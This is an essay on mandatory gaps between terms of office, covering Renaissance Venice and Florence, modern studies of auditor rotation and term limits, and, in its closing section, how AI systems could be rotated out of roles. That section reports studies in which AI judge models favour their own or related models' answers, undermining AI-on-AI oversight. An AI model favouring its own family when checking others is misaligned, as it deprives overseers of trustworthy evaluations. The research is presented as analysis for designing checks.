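One of the four also served the Inquisitors. He kept their files and accounts, recorded interrogations, handled letters in cipher and dealt with most of the informers. Eight men held this post between October 1630 and September 1651, often for only a year or two at a time. Seven held it in the next fifty years, and one of them, Angelo Nicolosi, dominated the post in the last third of the century.

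Nicolosi served six four-year terms between 1667 and 1701, separated by two-year gaps. In a memorandum of 1692, a colleague called these gaps *contumacie*, the word Venetians also used for a patrician's gap between offices. Under this pattern a man could hold a post two-thirds of the time, and Nicolosi held his for 24 of the 34 years. During the gaps he worked for the Senate, where he wrote nine volumes of annals in four years, so he never lost touch with government.

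### Did the secretaries make policy?

Some evidence suggests that Nicolosi influenced the Ten's decisions. In 1681 an official of the pope's ambassador wrote to Rome about a cleric on trial before the Ten for theft and other serious crimes. Influential churchmen were trying to save the cleric, and someone had asked Nicolosi to find a deft way to get the death penalty put to a vote when many members seemed to oppose it. The official added that the Ten deferred greatly to Nicolosi in its decisions.

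Nicolosi also shaped what the Inquisitors knew about their own powers. When he started the job, he found few records of their authority, so he spent two years searching the archives. In 1669, when the office was 130 years old, he presented them with a book of all the decisions that had established that authority. The three Inquisitors might leave office within months, so they were in no position to check whether he had left anything out.

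Still, this falls well short of showing that the secretaries ruled Venice. They had no vote, and the Inquisitors had to authorize the payments they made. The letter of 1681 is one outsider's report of a single case, in which Nicolosi was supposed to influence what the Ten voted on, not how they voted. But many informers did deliver their reports to his house. I would call this a limited but not trivial form of expertise capture, covering the agenda and the files.

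The secretaries gained from long service. The Ten gave Nicolosi an extra twelve ducats a month for life, when a senior secretary earned about 200 a year, and found chancery jobs for two of his nephews. Francesco Verdizzotti, who served the Inquisitors for twelve years before Nicolosi, became a patrician in 1667. About a hundred families bought or earned their way into the nobility in the second half of the seventeenth century, and 21 of them came from the citizen class.

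The Segretario alle voci, who policed the gaps between patricians' offices, was originally exempt from rotation and served for life. Besides his need for independence, Salmini links this tenure to the specialized nature of the work. He was also well paid. His salary rose to 100 ducats around 1530, and from 1606 he earned a fee for each set of written instructions he had copied for new officials, which could double it. Life tenure cannot have lasted unchanged, because Lonardi records that Verdizzotti took the post in 1637 and moved to the Senate in 1640, and that Nicolosi held it from 1651 to 1667. Both then worked for nobles whose elections they had supervised.

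### How patricians learned the work

One way Venetian nobles built up knowledge despite the gap was to train as lawyers. Jones (2010), in *Servants of the Republic*, follows 33 patricians with legal training between 1400 and 1509. They served most often as ambassadors, but they also governed mainland towns and held many of the leading offices at home. Their legal knowledge was useful in each of these jobs, so they could keep using it in other offices while barred from one.

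Raines describes other office-holders who prepared for their next post between terms by borrowing documents from the chancery or reading second copies of the registers that officials had chained to desks. A new governor took his written instructions with him. Ambassadors, and from the sixteenth century governors too, gave the Senate a formal report when they came home, which passed on some of what they had learned to their successors.

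Patricians learned most by doing related jobs. A man who had been an ambassador, a Savio and a member of the Ten had worked on foreign policy in three different roles by the time he was eligible for any of those posts again. Because the contumacia barred him only from the same office, little experience was lost, but the rule was also weak against a ruling group.

### Florence's chancellors and war commissions

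Experience was harder to pass on in Florence than in Venice because the whole Signoria changed at once. New priors, unlike new Savi in Venice, had no experienced colleagues to learn from.

The chancellor, who headed Florence's secretariat, supplied much of the experience that rotating officials lacked. One set of chancery instructions required him to explain the basic procedures of government to each new group of priors and give them a notebook summarizing the rules of their office. Coluccio Salutati, chancellor from 1375 to 1406, would have served under more than 180 Signorie. Bartolomeo Scala took the post in 1465, under the Medici, and still held it in 1497, three years after their expulsion.

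A chancellor drafted the republic's letters to foreign powers, which gave him influence, but he had no vote and the government could dismiss him. Niccolò Machiavelli, for example, second chancellor from 1498, persuaded the government to set up a militia and organized it himself, but lost his job when the regime fell in 1512. Afterwards he presented his years in office as an apprenticeship in the "art of the state". Guidi (2009), in *Esperienza e qualità dei tempi*, treats this claim as central to Machiavelli's thought.

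The Florentines made exceptions to their short terms of office during wars. The eight men who ran the war against the papacy from 1375 to 1378 had their powers renewed every year, and Machiavelli later praised how they had used those powers. By his time, a commission called the Ten, whose members served for six months, usually managed wars.

Many citizens distrusted these commissions because they brought experienced men back into government. In 1501 Cesare Borgia, the pope's son, marched an army into Florentine territory. A rumour spread that leading citizens had invited him, and the people then refused to elect a new Ten. Florence had no war commission when it resumed its campaign to recover Pisa the next spring, so the Signoria had to improvise with a handful of citizens.

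### Why Florence gave one man its highest office for life

The introduction to *Storia fiorentina* (2021) describes the four years before 1502 as perhaps the hardest in the republic's history. Pisa had been independent since 1494 and Pistoia was in civil war. In June 1502 Arezzo rebelled, and Florence lost most of the surrounding territory within weeks. Florence regained it only because the king of France sent troops.

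Francesco Guicciardini, later a statesman and historian, described the problems with rotation in a history of Florence he wrote in his mid-twenties. Because the Signoria changed every two months, he wrote, its members treated public business as someone else's. No one followed events in Italy continuously. Foreign rulers, he said, would not confide in a government that could not keep a secret and had nobody they could get to know. He also complained that money arrived so late that 100,000 ducats could not do what a hundred would have done earlier.

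Guicciardini also blamed the divieto directly. He argued that because of the long bars on a man and his house between terms, the priors and colleges were mostly weak men with little experience of government. His wording supports Leonardo Bruni's claim that a man's service barred his relatives for some time afterwards.

The best-qualified citizens made things worse by avoiding public service. They expected every mission to fail and did not want the blame, so they refused embassies, and many left their taxes unpaid, which kept them out of office. Guicciardini was hardly neutral, since his father was one of these reluctant ambassadors and he married the daughter of Alamanno Salviati, the prior who led the reform. But he admits that leading citizens also wanted change because they had lost standing, and that most people liked the existing system.

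Salviati and his allies first considered a council of twenty to a hundred citizens who would sit for life and handle important business, as the Senate did in Venice. They dropped the idea because they thought people would see it as a plot by the rich. They thought a single Standard-bearer of Justice with a long term would win support more easily, and they hoped he would later help them create the council.

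They then argued over how long he should serve. Some favored a term of three or five years, because the city could get rid of a bad choice and the man would behave better if he remembered that he would be a private citizen again. But Giovan Battista Ridolfi and others thought that a man with a fixed term would spend it scheming to extend it, and would be afraid to punish powerful men among whom he would soon have to live.

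The reformers settled on a three-year term for the Standard-bearer. Several opponents, who wanted no long-serving Standard-bearer at all, began shouting that he should serve for life, because they were sure the people would never accept that. They defeated the three-year bill, but their tactic helped bring about a life term, which Salviati's Signoria then proposed in a new bill that passed.

The law tried to make the post safe in other ways:

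- The Standard-bearer had to be at least fifty and could hold no other office.
- His sons could not sit in the Tre Maggiori, nor his brothers and nephews in the Signoria.
- He and his sons could not go into business.
- A group of leading magistrates could remove him by a three-quarters vote.

His powers changed little, except that he could now take part in criminal cases before any magistracy. The eight priors still changed every two months. The law also let the voters choose a man under a divieto or in tax arrears. Soderini may have needed this waiver, since Sepoltuario's *Soderini, Piero di Tommaso di Lorenzo di Tommaso di Guccio* lists him in one of the three leading offices in February 1501.

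More than 2,000 citizens met in the Great Council of Florence to vote on over 200 nominees. Three men got a majority in the first round, and only Piero Soderini did so in the second and third. Sepoltuario dates his election to 22 September 1502, and he took office in November. He was rich and eloquent, and had accepted missions that other leading men refused. He also had no children and few relatives, so he was unlikely to found a dynasty.

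### How it ended

Soderini held the post for almost ten years. He reformed the finances, and Florence recaptured Pisa in 1509 after fifteen years of trying. He did not become a tyrant. Opponents feared he would use Machiavelli's militia as a private army, but he never did, and he refused to take illegal measures against men plotting with the Medici.

Soderini also refused to set up the aristocratic council. Guicciardini thought the reformers should have foreseen this and created the council before choosing him, because nobody who has been given unrestricted power will limit it himself. Many leading citizens turned against Soderini, and some looked to the Medici.

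In the summer of 1512 the French, Piero Soderini's main allies, lost their hold on Italy. A Spanish army arrived in August and demanded that Florence remove Soderini and let the Medici return as private citizens. He tried to stay, but a group of young Medici supporters threatened him and forced him out on 31 August. The Medici were soon in control again.

Rivière, in *The Construction of Political Authority in the Governing Councils*, sees the life office as a major cause of the collapse, because it formalized a split between where Florentines debated policy and where they carried it out. That split probably explains why so few powerful citizens defended the regime. But a foreign army determined when the regime fell, and a Standard-bearer with a two-month term would hardly have handled that army better.

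### Guicciardini against Machiavelli

Machiavelli argued against long tenure in his *Discourses*, a commentary on Roman history that he wrote after losing his post. His chapter *That prolonged commands brought Rome to servitude* (English text from Standard Ebooks) begins with the consul Publius Philo, who was about to capture a city when his term ran out. The Senate sensibly let him stay on to finish the siege, but such extensions became more common as Rome's wars moved further away. Fewer men learned to command, and soldiers became loyal to their general instead of the Senate, which is how Marius, Sulla and Caesar found armies willing to follow them against the state. Machiavelli accepts that Rome might have built its empire more slowly without the extensions, but thinks it would have stayed free for longer.

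Guicciardini answered Machiavelli in notes on the *Discourses*. He agreed that long commands had given ambitious men an opportunity, but he thought the main cause of the republic's fall was the corruption of Roman politics. Sulla had no extended command when he first fought Marius. Caesar got his ten years in Gaul through a deal with Pompey and Crassus, so the extension was as much a result of the republic's decay as a cause of it. In healthier times, Rome had often prolonged commands and re-elected consuls during emergencies, and had benefited from doing so.

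The Florentine evidence supports Guicciardini's criticism of short terms. A prior served for only two months and could forget most of what he had learned before the mandatory gap ended. The Venetian evidence weakens his view if he means that rotation itself causes incompetence. Leading Venetians also had to leave office regularly, but they served for six months or a year, came back soon and did related work in between.

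Machiavelli's point about training holds for Venice, where 43 men gained experience as Inquisitors in one decade. It holds less well for Florence, where thousands of men had a turn in the leading offices but learned very little in two months. His point about loyalty fits the Medici, whose supporters depended on the family no matter who held office, but not Soderini, who had the longest tenure of any Standard-bearer and too few loyal followers to save him.

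The two men agreed more than this dispute suggests. Elsewhere in the *Discourses*, Machiavelli complains that republics act slowly because no magistrate can do anything alone. He recommends an emergency office, like the Roman dictatorship, that holds great power for a short, fixed time, and he praises Venice for letting a few citizens decide urgent matters. He also blames Soderini for being too patient with his enemies.

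Machiavelli made one argument for changing leaders that Guicciardini's notes on prolonged commands do not answer. He wrote that people rarely change their character, so a republic has an advantage over a prince because it can pick a cautious man when caution is needed and a bold one when it is not. Soderini's patience served Florence well for years, then ruined him when circumstances changed. But rotation on a fixed schedule would not have solved this problem. Florence replaced its priors about sixty times while Soderini was in office, and none of those changes put a bolder man in charge when the Spanish came.

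## What do modern studies of forced turnover show?

Historians cannot measure how much difference a mandatory gap made in Venice or Florence, because there was no otherwise identical city without the rule to compare either with. Modern researchers have been better able to study the effects of forced turnover. Some have changed how often people in a laboratory switch partners, and others have followed auditors who had to give up a client on a fixed date or mayors who could not stand again. Forced turnover helped in some settings and did harm in others, depending partly on who would otherwise have decided whether to keep the person on.

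### A bribery game in Bonn

In June 1998 the German federal government ordered regular staff rotation in posts exposed to corruption. Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999; journal version 2004) tested the idea on volunteers at the University of Bonn, most of them students.

Each player was either a firm or an official for thirty rounds. The instructions used neutral terms and never mentioned bribery. In every round the firm could offer the official between one and nine talers, the currency of the game. Making an offer cost the firm two talers. If the official accepted, the firm also paid the sum offered, and the official received three times that amount.

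The official then chose between a fair decision and one that favoured the firm. The favour was worth 20 talers to the firm and cost the official six. It also took three talers from each of the 16 other people in the session, so it gained the pair 14 talers and cost everyone else 48. These were the payoffs with no bribe and with a bribe of six talers:

| | Fair decision | Favour to the firm |
|---|---|---|
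| No bribe | Firm 36, official 36 | Firm 56, official 30 |
| Bribe of 6 accepted | Firm 28, official 54 | Firm 48, official 48 |
| Bribe of 6 refused | Firm 34, official 36 | Firm 54, official 30 |

Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk of "discovery", which wiped out both players' earnings and ended their game. A pair that exchanged a bribe in all thirty rounds had about a 9% chance of losing everything.

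An official who cared only about money and expected no further dealings would take the bribe and still make the fair decision. A firm that foresaw this would offer nothing. But if the two expected to meet again, the official had a reason to keep the bargain. Cheating on a bribe of six talers gained the official six, while losing the firm's trust cost 12 in each later round when it would have bribed again. The official therefore did better by keeping the bargain if one more such deal was more likely than not.

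The comparison data came from *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999), in which 18 pairs stayed together throughout. For the rotation version, Abbink recruited 54 new players and reshuffled the pairs every round.

| Average per round | Same partner | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Share of decisions favouring the firm | 43.3% | 14.3% |
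| Earnings per player, in talers | 29.59 | 32.22 |

Bribes fell by 44% and harmful decisions by 67%. Harmful decisions fell further because the officials received fewer offers and were less likely to favour the briber when they got one. They were no more likely to refuse a bribe, however, and some took the money and decided fairly.

The reshuffling was less thorough than the players believed. Abbink drew the pairs from groups of three firms and three officials, so a firm met the same official in about one round out of three, but neither could tell. A real tax office could hardly hide its officials' identities. The experiment also left out the cost of training replacements, which Abbink thought a government would have to weigh against the reduction in bribery.

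Later experiments confirm the effect on officials more clearly than the effect on bribers. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when they dealt with strangers, and German firms responded by offering fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (Špalek, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

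### Auditors who have to leave

The closest modern match to a contumacia is an Italian rule for firms that audit listed companies. Italy introduced it in 1975, and it took full effect in the mid-1980s. A company originally appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice. Since a 2006 reform, the appointment has been for a single nine-year term. After nine years the audit firm has to leave, and it cannot return to the same client for four years. This gap was three years until an EU rule lengthened it.

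Consob's *Comunicazione n. 0023665 del 27-3-2014* (2014), a notice from Italy's stock-market regulator, says the law is meant to prevent excessive familiarity between auditor and client. By the formula for terms and gaps, an Italian audit firm could audit the same client 75% of the time under the old gap, and can still do so about 69% of the time under the new one.

The European Union adopted a similar rule in 2014 for listed companies, banks and insurers, and it took effect in 2016. An audit firm can serve for at most ten years and must then wait four years before returning. Member states can set a shorter maximum, as Italy does, but the four-year gap still applies. They can also extend the maximum to 20 years if the company puts the work out to public tender, or to 24 if it hires two firms to audit it jointly.

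European regulators have had to deal with some of the same evasions as the Venetians and Florentines:

- The EU gap also binds other firms in the auditor's network within the Union, much as the divieto bound a man's relatives. Firms that the auditor has taken over or merged with count as part of it when regulators calculate how long it has served.
- A short absence does not restart the clock. If a firm leaves early and returns within four years, its earlier service still counts towards the maximum, according to guidelines from the CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators.
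- The individual partners in charge of an audit have to step down after seven years and stay away for three. Firms must replace their senior staff gradually and not all at once, as Venice did with the Savi.
- The outgoing firm has to give its successor access to its earlier reports to the client's audit committee.

The chair of the CEAOB is also subject to a gap. He or she serves for four years and can be re-elected only after another four years out of office, as in Harrington's equal vacation.

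### What happened when the auditors changed

Mandatory auditor rotation in Italy was expensive. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that outgoing auditors charged 7% more than normal in their final year, although they worked as hard as before. Their successors charged 16% less than normal in the first year and worked 17% more hours, so they earned roughly 28% less per hour. The new auditors later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount.

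Audit quality is harder to measure because outsiders can't watch the work. Researchers usually look at accruals, the income and costs that a company records before any cash changes hands. These depend on managers' judgement, and unusually favourable ones may mean the auditor was too lenient. Using measures of this general kind, Cameran and colleagues found that companies' reported earnings were less reliable in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years with the same auditor. They concluded that the Italian evidence did not support mandatory rotation.

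In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found a similar pattern but explained it differently. They studied 1,184 annual observations of 171 companies between 1985 and 2004. The unexplained part of these accruals was lower in the auditor's last three-year term than in the first, by an average of 1.2% of sales, so the accounts were more cautious. They argue that an auditor who challenged the managers in the first two terms risked losing the client, but in the last term the auditor could not be reappointed anyway. The auditor also knew that a competitor would soon examine the same books.

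Both explanations could be true, since an auditor in its eighth year knows the client better and has less reason to please it. The study period ends before the 2006 reform, which removed the two renewals. If quality still improved late in the nine-year terms that followed the reform, learning would be the more likely cause.

Separate evidence suggests that the early years are risky. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta cite a count of Consob's disciplinary measures against audit partners, 58% of which concerned auditors in their first three years with a client. Only 39% of the observations in their own sample came from those years. The two figures cover different sets of companies, so the comparison is rough.

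Replacing the audit partner may achieve more than replacing the audit firm. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, studied Italy from 2006 to 2012, when partners had to change after six years and firms after nine. Changing the partner was associated with a drop of 26% to 36% in their measures of doubtful earnings. Changing the firm as well brought no further improvement, and investors appeared to trust the accounts less afterwards. But the partners may have been more careful because they knew that a rival firm would eventually take over. Italy had no period with partner rotation alone, so the study could not test this.

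The result may not hold elsewhere. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, cites South African research that found the reverse. Auditors changed the difficult issues they highlighted in their reports after a change of firm but not after a change of partner.

Recent studies suggest that the timing of audit partner changes matters. If a partner serves seven years of a firm's nine-year term, the next partner has only two years left. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found that audit quality in Italy was lower under partners with the shorter period, and argue that these partners have little reason to get to know the client. *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality* (2025) examines audits that two partners sign. Quality was consistently higher when the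 partners left at different times than when they left together, and the difference was concentrated in the first year after the change.

The EU also hoped that rotation would give smaller firms more work. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* compares the affected companies with unlisted European companies, with the United States, which never adopted the rule, and with Italy, which already had it. The largest firms' share of the market fell little or not at all. Under either rule, two firms can alternate as a company's auditor indefinitely, so large firms can exchange clients as Venetian nobles exchanged seats.

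The wider literature is almost evenly divided. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, classified 128 studies and counted 43 favourable to rotation, 41 unfavourable, 33 neutral and 11 mixed. But of the 80 studies that dealt only with changing the audit firm, 52 came from countries that had never required it. These often compared long and short auditor-client relationships that either side could have ended, so they are weak evidence about forced departures. The Italian studies are more useful for judging a mandatory gap, even though they cover only one country.

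### Mayors and legislators

Under term limits, a politician who can't stand again has less reason to please voters, a drawback that auditor rotation largely avoids. Brazil is a good test because its mayors may serve two four-year terms in a row and can return after sitting out one. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used federal audits of municipalities chosen by public lottery. Mayors who could still seek re-election misappropriated 27% less money than mayors in their second term. The difference was larger where residents had less access to information and where the courts were less likely to punish corruption.

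So the chance of returning four years later was not enough to keep second-term mayors as honest as first-term ones. But the study doesn't show that Brazil would have less corruption without the term limit, because a mayor who could stay for twenty years might build a more profitable network.

Italian evidence suggests that this danger is real. Italy introduced a limit of two consecutive terms for mayors in 1993. Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017), in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, compared towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly won another term with those where the mayor had narrowly lost. They also used the extra term allowed to mayors already in office when the limit came in. Longer tenure led to fewer bidders for public works and higher costs. Local firms won more often, and the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly. This pattern resembles the behavior of the fixed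 pairs in the Bonn experiment, although the contracts alone can't prove bribery.

Mayors in Brazil were more corrupt in their last term, while auditors in Italy produced more cautious accounts in theirs. The results probably differ because different people control reappointment. A mayor is supposed to serve the voters who decide whether to re-elect him, so a term limit weakens their control over him. An auditor depends for reappointment on the company it is supposed to check, so a limit makes it more independent.

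When term limits force experienced legislators out, the main concern is who gains influence. Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, surveyed legislators in all fifty American states, some of which had limits. Where limits applied, legislators reported that governors and the bureaucracy had gained influence, while party leaders and committee chairs had lost it. The limits had almost no effect on what kinds of people won seats. The survey recorded legislators' impressions, which are weak evidence about lobbyists, who often prefer to keep their influence quiet. Some of the states with limits banned members for life, which is harsher than a mandatory gap.

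### What the results suggest about Venice and Florence

The modern evidence supports Guicciardini's complaint that frequent changes left Florence with inexperienced officials. Auditors seem to need years to learn a client's business, and Florentine priors served for only two months. The study of staggered partners also supports the Venetian practice of replacing the Savi in groups. Florence replaced all nine members of the Signoria at once, which was probably a damaging mistake even apart from their short terms.

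It is also more plausible that a gap helped expose financial misconduct. An official who knew a successor would soon have his ledgers was in much the same position as an Italian audit firm in its last term. The same reasoning supports Venice's 1551 decision to impose a gap on the Avogadori, the state attorneys.

Term limits in American legislatures shifted influence to governors and bureaucrats, which fits the suspicion that permanent secretaries gained from rotation in Venice. But the secretaries probably gained less, because a Venetian noble barred from one office could move straight to a related one, while American legislatures lose experienced members for years or for good.

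The Bonn experiment offers little support for the claim that the gap prevented corrupt bargains among Venetian nobles. Rotation worked in the experiment because it turned partners into strangers. Venetian nobles knew one another and were often related by marriage, and a man who broke a promise would sit in the Great Council with the people he had cheated for the rest of his life. A gap of one or two years only postponed the next deal. A noble in contumacia could also return a favour immediately with his vote, whereas a player in Bonn who had been paired with someone new had no way to repay the previous partner.

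Roles in the experiment were also fixed, with firms always offering the bribes and officials always making the decisions, whereas Venetian nobles were sometimes candidates and sometimes voters. The victims in Bonn learned what the other pairs had done only after the game ended, and they could not punish anyone. Members of Venice's Great Council could vote against men they distrusted, as they did in 1582.

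Medici rule resembles the experiment even less, because Cosimo's accoppiatori chose who could hold office next, while no player in Bonn could influence the random pairing.

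## Can an AI system be made to leave office?

In the simplest sense, an AI system leaves a post when its operator (the person or organisation that deploys or directs it) stops giving it work. Suppose a research ministry has used one system for years to decide which grant applications to fund. Officials could send next year's applications to another system and bring the old one back after a gap, much as Venice did with its ducal councillors. But if the replacement is a newer model from the same company, very little may change.

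### What holds the office?

Most current systems of this kind run on a large language model. The model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Developers release a series of versions, and data centres run many copies of each at once. The operator can also store the system's memory, such as notes on past applicants, in files that a different model could read. A rule about leaving office could apply to the weights, the version, the individual copy or the memory.

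| Office-holder under the rule | How it leaves | What the gap means |
|---|---|---|
| A running copy | The operator shuts it down | That copy stays off while others work |
| The weights | The operator stops using them for the job | The developer keeps them in storage |
| A version | The operator switches to another version | Nobody uses the old version for the job |
| Memory and records | The operator seals the files | The system in post works without them |

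Shutting down one copy of an AI model doesn't remove the model from office, because the next copy has the same weights. Copies already replace one another all the time. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how successive messages in one conversation can go to servers in New York, Texas and California. A larger panel of copies wouldn't help much either. In the forecasting experiments of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, because they tended to be wrong together.

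A rule about weights or versions is easy to evade, because a little extra training changes the weights and a developer can easily assign a new version number. Sealing the memory cuts the system off from its past decisions but leaves the same judgement in office. That could still be useful if the ministry was worried that the system had built up a fixed view of particular applicants.

Philosophers have asked what in an AI system could count as a mind, if anything could. Beckmann and Butlin's candidates include the model as it takes part in a single conversation. By that standard, a system that opened a new conversation for each application would have a new office-holder every few minutes. Its terms would be far shorter than a Florentine prior's, and every holder would decide in the same way. David Chalmers prefers the thread, a conversation that can continue even when one model replaces another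 partway through.

Others draw the boundary more widely. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) lists six framings of an AI's identity from work by Douglas and colleagues, including the weights, the character and the lineage. Loi suggests that people may recognise a manner as typical of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, without knowing which model produced it, and that the same character could occur in different models. Nobody has properly tested this hypothesis, but it is closer to what matters for rotation, because the ministry needs a new office-holder that might decide differently, wherever one mind ends and another begins.

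### Retirement and return

A retired model can be restored exactly as it was if its weights are kept. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of those it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* having seen nothing comparable from other developers at the time.

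An AI model can remain available after it is retired. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying subscribers of its chat service. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter for its essays, after its answers in a retirement interview included a request for somewhere to share its reflections. The company has not promised to do the same for other models.

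An outside authority can also remove a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to shut down two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026). Both were active again by late November, when Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page listed them among 16 active Claude models. The episode shows that a model can be withdrawn and restored within months, although the government did not intend the shutdown as a form of rotation.

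The same page shows why a gap for a single version would make little sense. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in its name, and most of its other models from 2025 were in service for similar periods. If a version served the ministry for one year and then had to sit out two, it would become eligible again about two years after its developer had withdrawn it. Few officials would want the stored weights, which would have learned nothing during the gap, while a Venetian noble could learn from related posts as he waited. The gap would therefore amount to a lifetime ban for a version, and only a whole family of models could realistically take turns in office.

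### What counts as a relative?

A model family here means models that share a base model, a developer or much of their training data. Researchers can measure whether models in the same family favour one another, as Florence assumed kinsmen would.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. They measured resemblance by shared mistakes, after allowing for chance. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, the basic version of the measure gives a similarity of 0.5. The researchers refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to each answer.

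Nine judge models then marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that correlation arose because weak models are both less accurate and less similar to the judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of those from a large Llama model, made by Meta. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

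Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, came closer to measuring degrees of kinship. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. The researchers measured bias as how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average win rate that the two judges in a pair gave that student. They then varied the relationship for the pair of students trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini.

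| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the student's training data | Average bias |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias almost disappeared when the judges were GPT-4o and Llama. Where it did appear, it was hard to detect. The judges did little better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers, although a simple classifier could tell the students apart 82% of the time.

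Newer models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight unsigned answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Judges also placed the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, although this figure includes their own answers. The bias was slightly smaller when judges were told who wrote each answer, so hiding authorship did not reduce it.

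Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, removed the overlap by never letting a model judge its own answers. In 9,312 judgements across four open model families, each family still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judges than from the others. Much of this seems to come from familiarity, because the judges could more easily predict text from their own family. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) looked for the same pattern among three families and found none.

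### Traits that pass through training

Models can also inherit traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that isn't just numbers and train a student model on the rest. A student that started from the same base model as the teacher often begins to name owls as its favourite animal.

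Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median rise was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% did, and the median rise was under one percentage point.

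Researchers still dispute how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect vanished when they retrained the whole student instead of a small add-on, and usually vanished when they changed the instructions at the top of the conversation. Feng and colleagues replied that the result depends on the amount and kind of training. With about 26,000 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully retrained student chose cats 3% of the time, while one with the smallest add-on chose them 87% of the time. Full retraining also passed on the preference when they used far more data. A preference for cats is also very different from a biased view of grant applications.

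### Why a successor resembles a brother

A new model from the same developer has usually learned from much of the same data as the old one, and sometimes from the old one's output. If the old model overrated confident writing, the new one may well do the same. If the ministry asks it to review its predecessor's decisions, it will probably approve too many of them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) provides the nearest direct evidence on successors. It found that LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images and text, tended to favour the models that came after it.

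A check by a model from the same family is still better than no check. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model from the same family raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74% on questions where a false appeal to authority had misled the first. A second model from another family did better on three of the four kinds of bias tested.

The Venetian contumacia would have let the successor take over at once, as it let one brother follow another. A rule like the Florentine divieto would make the whole family of models wait. Company names alone would not be enough to identify that family, just as Florence could not rely on surnames. Li and colleagues' student models came from Mistral and Alibaba, but they resembled GPT-4o after training on its answers.

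### How many families would it take?

If one model's service bars its whole family, a single seat needs at least (*t* + *g*) / *t* unrelated families, where *t* is the length of the term and *g* is the length of the gap. The seat needs two families if the gap is as long as the term, and three if the gap is twice as long. A panel of three models from different families, with a gap of two terms, would need nine.

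Florence had hundreds of families to draw on. In late 2026 three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made the strongest models available to the public, so a gap of two terms would require all three to fill one seat. Ansari and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much performance would be lost. The best model from each model family scored 23.11 out of 25 for Anthropic, 21.65 for OpenAI, 21.08 for Google and 17.52 for Alibaba. If the model families took equal turns, the average score would fall as the gap grew.

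| Gap, with a one-year term | Families needed | Average score | Loss against always using the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 23.11 | – |
| 1 year | 2 | 22.38 | 3% |
| 2 years | 3 | 21.95 | 5% |
| 3 years | 4 | 20.84 | 10% |

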